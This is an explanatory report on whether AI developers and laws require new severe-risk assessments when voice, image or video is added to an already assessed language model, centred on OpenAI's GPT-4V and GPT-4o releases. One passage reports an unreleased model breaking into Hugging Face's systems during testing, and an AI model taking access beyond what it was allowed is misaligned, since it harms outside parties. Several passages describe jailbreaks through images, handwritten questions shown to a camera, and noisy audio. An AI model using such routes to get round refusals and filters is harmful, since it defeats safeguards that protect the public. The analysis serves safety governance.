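# Adding Voice, Image and Video to an Already Assessed Language Model: When Are the Risks Assessed Again?

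## What it means to add voice, images or video to an assessed model

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions, writes and programs in text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both run on such models. A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, speech, still images or video. ChatGPT started in 2022 with text alone. Since then OpenAI and Google have gradually added other modalities, sometimes to a model that people were already using.

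Before a major release, both companies test whether the model could help someone do extreme damage, for instance by making a biological weapon. Most of these tests use text. If the company later adds voice to the model, it has to decide whether the earlier results still apply to the version it is about to release. The companies have not decided this the same way each time. OpenAI, for example, took two different approaches within three months in 2026.

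Suppose a company sells a text-only assistant. Before release, it tested the model in biology and found that it could give a beginner real help towards making a known pathogen. The company therefore trained the model to refuse such requests and added a filter that checks every exchange. A year later, it lets users show the assistant things through their phone's camera and hear its answers aloud. How much of the biology assessment still holds depends partly on how the engineers built these features.

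### Chained systems and native models

The older way to give a language model a voice is to chain separate models. One turns the user's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, describe this design in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. Running the parts in series made the system slow and lost cues such as tone and pacing. A camera can be added in the same way, with one model describing the photograph in words and the language model receiving only the description.

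A native multimodal model is a single network that takes in or produces several modalities directly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an "omni model" of this kind. It accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images. It answers speech in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation.

The two designs need different tests. In a chain, a spoken biology question reaches the language model as text, perhaps with a word or two wrong. The old text results apply to that model almost unchanged, and the new things to check are whether the transcription is accurate and whether the synthetic voice could pass for a real person's. A native model takes in the sound itself, so a whisper, a sob or a second person talking in the room may change the answer.

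A model's audio output may also include sounds that a transcript doesn't record. For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed background noise, sound effects and an unexpected voice as examples. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which would look like ordinary speech in a transcript.

Even so, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech largely by converting existing written test questions to audio with a speech generator, playing them to the model and, in most cases, scoring only the words of the reply. This let it reuse years of test material. The method is a sensible way to find out whether a model answers a question differently when it is spoken, but it reveals little about the effects of intonation or a noisy room because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the generated questions contain little of either. Some written material, such as equations, is also nearly useless as a test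 when read aloud.

The same distinction applies to pictures. If a language model writes a request to a separate image generator, the generator draws the picture using what it learned in its own training. In March 2025 OpenAI instead built image generation into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents this as a benefit, because the model can use everything it has learned when it draws. This helps an illustrator, but it also means that the invented company's assistant can now draw labelled diagrams of biology it could once describe only in words.

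Some products combine the two designs. GPT-Live, the voice system that Uberti and Malkani describe, uses a native speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, but it passes harder questions to a separate, stronger model. Parts of OpenAI's safety systems still work on separate written messages, so a server has to use partial transcripts and timing to split the continuous conversation into turns. If the invented company built its assistant this way, the model it had already assessed would still answer the difficult biology questions, but a new and less familiar model would handle the speech.

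### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also lists the risk categories OpenAI tracks, which are kinds of ability that could lead to such harm. Since April 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

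A risk must meet five conditions to become a tracked category. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and the ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, new (people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions suit weapons better than slow effects on opinion or attachment. Persuasion used to be a tracked category. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI would no longer evaluate it specifically, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk there. Voice is an obvious feature to test for persuasion, so the change directly affects what a developer has to do when adding it.

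Each category has capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. Both thresholds concern what the model makes possible, whether its help comes as text, speech or images. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in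 some domains.

The invented assistant has real counterparts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

Developers run two kinds of test, and the difference matters when they add a new modality. A capability assessment measures what a model could help someone do, with its refusals set aside as far as possible. For GPT-4o's biology assessment, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned each person to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a special research version that did not refuse. A model's uplift is how much better people do with it than without it. A safeguard test checks whether the model's refusals and filters, once back in place, stop harmful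 output. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the two kinds of test in separate parts.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. OpenAI then publishes the main findings in a system card. Google's equivalent is the model card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dozens, with separate entries for audio, image and video models. A separate card shows that Google documented that modality separately, but the reader has to open the card to find out whether anyone tested the modality for severe risks.

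A developer can also rely on an earlier model's results instead of running the tests again, which is called carry-over. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives an example. Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of Google's critical levels and Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, so Google used the Pro results for both. This reasoning is sound as long as the new model is less capable in every relevant way. It is harder to apply when the new model is weaker at reasoning but can see or talk and the assessed model could not.

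OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. The reasons, which were unrelated to voice or images, were that Astra had come close to the Critical level and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during testing.

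### What a new modality can change

Adding voice, images or video to a model can change what the model can do, how its output affects people, and whether its safeguards still work. Any one of these can change without the others.

The first change is in what the assistant can help a user do. With a camera, a beginner can show it a culture that has gone wrong instead of having to describe the problem in text. Beginners are often bad at describing the one detail that matters. OpenAI's outside testers found in 2024 that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth from an image, though it made frequent mistakes with complicated scientific figures. Generated images can help too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to assist a novice. Voice probably adds less knowledge than a camera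 does, although it leaves both hands free at the bench. The invented company based its safeguards on the uplift it had measured in text, so it has not planned for any extra uplift. If the text model had been rated just under High, adding the camera might have raised it to High.

The same words can affect people more when a warm voice speaks them. OpenAI suggested in the GPT-4o card that a human-like voice could lead users to trust the model more than they should, and it saw early testers talk to the model as they might to a companion. Suppose a lonely customer of the invented company starts talking to the assistant every night. The biology assessment is still correct, because the model knows no more biology than before, but it doesn't cover how the voice affects this customer.

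Safeguards built for text may also fail on other inputs. The assistant learned to refuse from typed requests, and its filter reads text, so a user who photographs a forbidden question written on paper may get past both. Refusal transfer is the extent to which refusals trained in text also hold in another modality. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains that text-based searches cannot find an attack hidden in a picture. OpenAI tested for this problem with screenshots of known attacks and with pictures in place of words, such as a knife for "kill". With GPT-4o, it had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

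A capability assessment would miss this kind of failure because it deliberately sets refusals aside. A model can become more dangerous in public use without gaining any new knowledge, because the knowledge it already had has become easier to extract. Conversely, the camera can make the model more useful to a would-be poisoner even if the model still refuses every request it refused before.

### Seven releases, 2023 to 2026

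These releases come up again and again in the argument over retesting.

- **September 2023:** OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to read images, under the name GPT-4V, and let GPT-4's existing assessment stand for biological and chemical weapons.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-4o with voice, for which it ran the severe-risk tests in text and repeated only the persuasion test in audio.
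- **March 2025:** With OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) GPT-4o began to produce pictures itself, and a short addendum to its system card dealt with the added risks.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 after a biology test designed for generated images.
- **May 2026:** Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which turns text, images, audio and video into video with sound, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) deals with safety mainly through content policy, filters and watermarks.
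- **July 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-Live, and in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) it paired new voice tests for everyday harms with reliance on the underlying models' safeguards for biology.
- **September 2026:** For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* the company reworked its existing biology and cybersecurity questions so that the model had to write its answers inside an image.

These releases reflect three views of retesting. The first is that each modality needs its own tests, because testers cannot tell from text results what a camera or a voice adds or which safeguards it weakens. The second is that the existing assessment still applies as long as the new version is no more capable in the tracked categories and the old safeguards still cover it. The third is that the harms of generated media, such as faked videos of real people, belong under product policy (content rules,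 filters and watermarks) and fall outside the severe risks that a safety framework is meant to catch.

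## What framework texts and laws say about new modalities

The invented company has built its camera feature, and someone now has to decide whether the old biology assessment is still valid. The company's safety framework should contain a trigger, meaning a condition that requires a new assessment. In the frameworks and laws of 2026, adding a modality is almost never a trigger by itself. A developer usually has to reassess a model if it has become materially more capable or if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, and the developer usually judges this itself.

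To compare the texts, suppose a company adds live video input to its assistant and changes nothing else. The assistant already meets a threshold like OpenAI's High for biology, and the company built its safeguards for text.

Four company documents matter most here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own safety policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The other two are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

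| Framework | Modality | What leads to a new assessment | Who decides | Manipulation as a risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Not in the trigger, though "significant new features" are an example | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | Safety Advisory Group, in doubtful cases | No |
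| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Not mentioned | A material change in capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, or a serious incident | OpenAI, advised by the same group | Yes, exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | One factor in judging whether a model has changed | New or greater capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Google, through an unnamed "governance function" | Yes, exploratory |
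| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Not in the capability thresholds | Reports on all deployed models, with updates on single models in between | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | No |

### What sets off a new assessment

OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated release if there is "a plausible chance" that it will reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that level. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways severe harm could occur in a particular deployment, matches each to a safeguard, and records how well the safeguard works.

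OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that its framework covers. Adding camera input to an existing model fits one of them, a significant change in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding "significant new features". The change counts only if it makes the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

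The general rule has little effect on the invented assistant. The model is already at High in biology, and the company has a Safeguards Report for that level. Any extra help the camera gives beginners still falls within that level. The rule would apply only if the model had a plausible chance of reaching Critical, and a camera alone is unlikely to let an expert design a new pathogen.

The example about new features is more demanding. If the report covers only misuse through typed requests, with a text filter as the safeguard, it doesn't address a handwritten question shown to the camera, and it would be hard to call it reasonably applicable. The company could reply that the same refusals and account monitoring still apply, and OpenAI does expect to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next. But the company would be assuming that the refusals work on video, which is in doubt.

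A text model below High would get easier treatment. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. If OpenAI fine-tuned such a model to accept video, it would ordinarily add no safety measures unless it had reason to think that video input had made the model much better at biology. This default is awkward because the obvious way to get such a reason is to test the model.

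If the framework applies, the model goes through automated tests before release, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI does not require these tests to use the new modality, but it aims to measure everything an attacker could get out of the model with the strongest settings and the best available tools. Its biology category includes help with laboratory work, and its tests cover troubleshooting. A beginner whose laboratory culture had failed would surely use the camera to show it to the model, so retesting in text alone would fall short of OpenAI's own aim.

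All this comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, promised only that the company would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, using the two conditions in version 2 almost word for word. It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28.

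Under version 2, OpenAI should also halt further development in this situation until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The new safeguards, described in blog posts, cover monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, and they don't change the clause about new features. In some respects OpenAI did more than version 2 specified, without first changing the text, which is a reason for caution about treating any of these clauses as a full account of what a company does.

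Google's framework has a more explicit procedure. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. To judge how much a model has changed, Google looks at its provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

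Live video would probably meet the first condition, since being able to see is a meaningful new capability for a text model. Whether it meets the second depends on why Google accepted the old risk. If the text model was below every threshold, Google accepted the risk because the model lacked the ability to contribute much to severe harm, so the answer depends on whether video adds that ability. The invented assistant, however, is above the threshold, and its risk is acceptable only because its safeguards work. A filter that cannot process video undermines that justification, so on a fair reading, Google's rule would require a new assessment.

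Google's procedure could still miss the addition of a camera. Google usually checks for material changes when it finishes a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. If engineers put a captioning model in front of an unchanged language model, there may be no such round and therefore no check. The captions would give the language model information that its users could not have typed, so the risk might change anyway.

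Google defines a frontier model as one whose reasoning and ability to act as an agent come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A separate video generator that reasons poorly could fall outside this definition, even if it makes excellent pictures. Google says that it "may" check models behind the frontier for material changes, but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic's policy differs in that it relies mainly on reports that each cover many models. Anthropic (2026) introduced these Risk Reports in February 2026 to quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and in May it refined how it handles updates on individual models between reports. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic notes that a developer might cover a broad category of models with a single analysis and so not need a new one for each release. The invented company could try to include its camera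 in such an analysis.

The required content of the analysis offers more support for testing the camera. For a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that use of their "product surfaces" will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A camera is a new product surface, so the argument has to be extended to it, whether or not the result counts as a new model. Anthropic also plans to keep its classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers, at least as robust as its first set. A classifier that missed a request because it arrived on video would not meet that standard.

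METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon's 2025 framework calls for a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully enhance a deployed model's capabilities. This would cover camera input that improved the model's help with laboratory work, but perhaps not camera input that only made its refusals easier to evade. Microsoft's 2025 framework starts with general capability tests and reserves deeper assessment for the models they flag. Those tests might miss the effect of camera input that helps a great deal in a laboratory but hardly changes a general score.

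### Who decides, and who finds out

These triggers use words such as "plausible", "significant", "material" and "reasonably", so their effect depends heavily on who applies them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A board committee oversees the leadership's later decisions about safeguards.

OpenAI publishes its test results for "major deployments", and its employees can ask for summaries of results and recommendations. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing a decision that a new feature was outside the framework's scope. If a system card has no biology test for a camera feature, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the group considered the matter and found the old reports adequate, or whether nobody raised it.

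Google DeepMind reveals less about who makes its decisions. It releases a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the framework does not identify that function. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. That criticism is fair, particularly on modality, because the framework shows that Google considers modality but not how much weight Google gives it.

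Anthropic provides for somewhat more outside review. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report since April 2026 and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. An outside reviewer could object that a report did not address camera input, but depending on when the review takes place, the objection could come after users already have the feature.

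### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals with modality more directly than any of the company frameworks. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign.

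The Code uses the term systemic risk for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Appendix 1.3.1 lists model capabilities that can be sources of such risk, and point 12 is the capability to process several modalities. A signatory that adds camera input therefore has to take it into account when identifying the model's risks, but this duty does not by itself oblige the signatory to run any particular test.

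Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report, the account of risks and safeguards that it gives the EU's AI Office, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material respect. A material change in the model's capabilities or affordances can be such a ground. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use a tool or receive pictures from a phone.

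If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the update before the change reaches the market. Adding live video is deliberate, so if the change is also material, the invented company must test the camera before launching it.

Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk being assessed. If an assistant can watch someone work at a lab bench, video is plainly relevant to biological risk, and a retest with only typed questions would be hard to defend. None of the company frameworks has an equally clear rule.

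Still, the Code does not require a company to repeat assessments that remain appropriate. Adding camera input doesn't invalidate the invented company's tests of its model's knowledge of pathogens. But the company lacks evidence about how much the model helps a user who shows it something, and whether it refuses requests made on video.

Appendix 2.2 makes a further exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already found acceptable. Broadly, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks.

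If the benchmarks were in text, the assistant with the camera would easily pass the benchmark condition, because it would score about the same with the camera on or off, but that result would give the company almost no information about the camera's risks. The other conditions are harder to meet, because a beginner could show the assistant a failed culture and get it corrected, which is a different route from having to describe it in words, and because the company knows that its filter checks only text. The exception therefore seems a poor fit for the camera, although the company also makes the first judgement about whether it fits.

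OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary of how it follows the Code, gives three examples of when OpenAI would update a Model Report: a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The camera could fall under either of the first two, depending on how the engineers built it. The passage on updates commits OpenAI to updating the report "as appropriate" once it has completed a risk assessment, but does not repeat the Code's deadline for deliberate changes. The omission may matter little in a summary, since OpenAI still has to follow the Code it signed.

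OpenAI also plans lighter tests at certain points, such as the release of an updated model, to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. These tests are a sensible first step when a model gains camera input, as long as they include that input. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2.

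### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It leaves most decisions about testing to developers, but they must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report.

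The company largely decides whether adding the camera makes the assistant a substantially modified version. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the examples of material change that OpenAI drew up for the EU, but it doesn't separately define substantial modification. The phrase may come into wider use, because Anthropic has proposed a federal transparency standard that would have developers update their published information if they substantially modify a model.

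The transparency report must also list the modalities of output that the model supports. This is the California law's only provision on modality, and it doesn't cover live video from a camera, which is an input. The invented company could add video without changing that line of its report, but it would have to list audio if it later let the assistant answer aloud. Yet the camera is probably more important than spoken answers for a beginner in a laboratory. Even a complete list would not show whether anyone had tested the model for severe risks.

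If the company publishes a new report, the law requires it to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, but not to carry out a new one for the camera. A company that relied on its text results would comply by describing them accurately.

Whether the law covers a new modality also depends on how engineers build it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning of the original model. A very large text model that learns to accept video therefore stays within the law, but a small vision model that the company trains separately and places in front of it may not count as a frontier model.

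The same analysis describes an exemption for information available from a public source in substantially the same form. Many text answers about biology might qualify, since textbooks contain similar material. Advice about the particular lab dish a user shows on camera has no such public source, so the exemption should be less useful to a developer once its model can process images or video.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with an agreement that the legislature would amend it to match California's law more closely. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. How the Act applies to the camera probably depends on the same judgement about whether the company has substantially modified its model.

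### Where manipulation counts as a severe risk

A camera might also change how well the assistant can influence its user, since it could see the user's face and home and adapt what it said. Whether the company has to consider this depends heavily on the document, and OpenAI's own two documents differ. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework has a category for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and interference in elections. OpenAI probably included this category because the EU Code singles out four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A template that METR (2025) wrote for companies following the Code has the same four categories.

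Including manipulation as a category has changed little so far. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no levels for it. It believes monitoring after release and other safeguards around the model often suit these risks better than tests before release. If the camera made the assistant more manipulative, a company following this approach would expect to find out after release, when people were already using it. OpenAI (2026) also still describes the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover manipulation, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

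Anthropic's thresholds cover manipulation only where a badly aligned model might manipulate its users or the evidence about its own safety, not where a person uses the model to manipulate the public. However, Anthropic deals with legal requirements in documents separate from this policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) mentions cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control as examples of the risks in Anthropic's plan for California.

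California's law has no category for manipulation either. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon. The 2025 frameworks of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also left out manipulation. All three covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's also covered automated AI research, and Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy. xAI's 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control.

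Google DeepMind is the only one of these companies with a defined threshold for manipulation in its main safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", reasonably resulting in additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The threshold fits an assistant that watches a user's face during a long conversation, but it fits a generated video much less well, because the people deceived by a faked speech may never have interacted with the model that made it.

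## The view that each new modality needs its own tests, and the GPT-4o voice assessment

Most rules in force in 2026 let developers judge whether adding a camera or voice to a model matters enough to test. Some researchers think text results are a poor basis for that judgement, and that developers should test a model again in each modality they add. OpenAI came close to this view when it added voice to GPT-4o in 2024, though only for some risks.

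### The argument for separate tests

The argument for testing each modality separately begins with abilities that text tests cannot measure. GPT-4V, for example, could sometimes tell which city a photograph showed. Nobody could have learned this from GPT-4's written tests, because they contain no photographs.

A model's output can also be unexpected. In June 2024, OpenAI accidentally gave a few users GPT-4o's new voice before its release. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) links to a recording in which the model tells a spooky story and adds background thunder that a transcript would not show.

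A new modality can also change how the same words affect people. OpenAI's GPT-4V card cites earlier research in which people were more likely to believe a statement, true or false, when it came with a picture. GPT-4o's testers got the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud and worried that an emotional delivery would make the theories more convincing. Scoring only the text of the reply can't show whether they were right, because the score would be the same however the words were spoken.

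Safeguards can also fail. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure when given only a picture. A photograph and a sentence can also be harmless separately but make a harmful request together. *Beyond Text* (2025), a study of attacks on models that can see or hear, warns that testing in a single modality gives developers false confidence.

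Few people would deny that such changes are possible, but GPT-4o offers some evidence that developers cannot reliably predict them without testing. Its testers feared that speech would make false claims more persuasive. After running a trial, OpenAI rated the voice lower than the text on persuasion.

Taken literally, though, this view would require too much testing. Text results are some evidence about other modalities, because a model that cannot explain in writing how to grow a pathogen is unlikely to manage it aloud. It is also unclear which changes would require new tests. A new language, a strong accent and a noisy street all change the test conditions, and a model that accepts text, sound and video together allows more combinations than anyone could check.

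A more workable version of this view requires a new test whenever someone can describe a plausible way the modality would change the result. By that standard, the invented company has to run biology tests with its camera, but it could probably skip a spoken version of a programming test.

In 2023, a developer who accepted the argument would have found few tests to run. Weidinger, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2023) reviewed the available safety tests in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* and found that most were for text. They counted four public tests for audio and none for video. They suggested that one reason may be that text systems spread first and so attracted more research. They also found few tests of any kind for how people interact with a model. A developer needs such tests to find out whether adding a voice changes the model's effect on users.

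Researchers have since written many more tests, but they still have gaps. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, notes that earlier safety benchmarks for generated images and video mainly used text prompts. The newer generators also accept images, audio and video.

### The GPT-4V precedent

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, it accepted much of this argument. OpenAI wrote in the card that images widen the range of risks beyond those of a text model, and it tested for several of the new ones. It checked whether the model would identify people in photographs, guess at their character from their appearance, or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. After training, the model refused to identify people more than 98% of the time. Medically trained testers found that the model could mix up left and right in a scan, an error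 that a written medical exam would not reveal.

OpenAI learned from early users too. More than a thousand developers tried the model over three months, and samples of their traffic showed people asking about diagnoses and medication. A pilot with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people, grew from about 200 testers to 16,000. One tester complained that the model had very confidently described an item that was not on the menu.

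For the most severe risks, OpenAI took the opposite approach. It applied GPT-4's assessment of chemical, biological and other weapons and of self-replication to GPT-4V, explaining in a footnote that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in those areas. It described no test supporting this statement.

Some chemistry results elsewhere in the card support the footnote's claim. The model gave a tester instructions for making a dangerous compound, but the instructions were wrong, and it misidentified drawings of the fentanyl and cocaine molecules. The claim was therefore probably right in 2023, but largely because the model read chemical diagrams badly, and that reason would not apply to a better model.

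### From the text launch to the voice release

ChatGPT could speak before GPT-4o, but it relied on a chain of separate models and took three to five seconds to answer. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which generates speech itself, in stages. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced the launch on May 13, with text and image input and text output only. OpenAI held back the audio because it presented "a variety of novel risks", and promised a system card covering every modality.

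On June 25 OpenAI postponed the voice by a month, partly because, it said, the model had to get better at detecting and refusing certain content (Engadget, *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants*, 2024). OpenAI began releasing the voice to a small group of paying users on July 30 and promised a detailed safety report for early August (iClarified, 2024). The card followed on August 8.

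The first users could therefore talk to the model nine days before they could read how OpenAI had tested it, though Axios (2024) had already reported OpenAI's figures of more than 100 outside testers and 45 languages. Most subscribers got access later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* dates the wider release to the week of September 24, more than six weeks after the card was published. That release excluded the EU, the UK and a few other European countries.

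*Introducing the Realtime API* explains that OpenAI relied on this assessment again when it offered the same speech model to outside developers. Outside testing of the developer version had still been under way in August.

Two press reports raised doubts about the tests OpenAI ran before the May launch. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had compressed its severe-risk tests into a single week and had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in October, put the testing period at nine days and cited a source who said that safety staff had worked more than 20 hours a day.

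Sources told Kahn and colleagues that the testing was not quite finished at launch. A researcher later told coworkers that GPT-4o might be High on persuasion, a rating that would have barred its release. OpenAI rejected this account and said the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests.

Both reports depend on anonymous sources, but a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the one-week timeline to the Post. He said the week had been long enough, though "squeezed", and that the feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again". His team had done practice runs beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that its members would have little time to study the results. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have released an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already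 tested.

OpenAI's voice tests continued for weeks after the May launch, and none of this shows that they were rushed. The single week of text testing in spring still matters to the voice release, because OpenAI tested three of its four severe-risk categories only in text. The August card gives the same four ratings as a scorecard dated May 8. OpenAI mentions a final round of tests before launch but does not say when it took place. Unless it repeated the text tests over the summer, the voice release relied on the results from that week.

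### How OpenAI tested the voice

The outside testers were red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems before release. They came from 29 countries and worked between early March and late June 2024, in four phases that OpenAI describes in the card.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
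| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and longer |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions, with better safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Longer, in real time |

The groups add up to 170, so some people probably took part more than once. OpenAI had counted just over 70 outside experts at the May launch, and it apparently kept recruiting after releasing the text version.

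The order of the phases was sensible, because early testers found problems while engineers could still change the training, and the last group held live voice conversations in the iPhone app, as customers would. The testers' fields ranged from biology and cybersecurity to psychology and child safety. OpenAI turned many of their findings into tests it could repeat and score, and some into training data.

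The last phase also included video, so a biologist could in principle have shown the model a laboratory bench. However, the scientific examples OpenAI published concern text and still images.

Red teaming can uncover a problem without showing how common it is. To measure that, OpenAI relied heavily on the written tests it had converted into speech. Besides lacking noise and intonation, these tests make every score less reliable, because any wrong answer may be due to the speech generator garbling the question. OpenAI avoided or rewrote questions full of symbols because it assumed few users would read them aloud, which is a fair assumption about ordinary customers.

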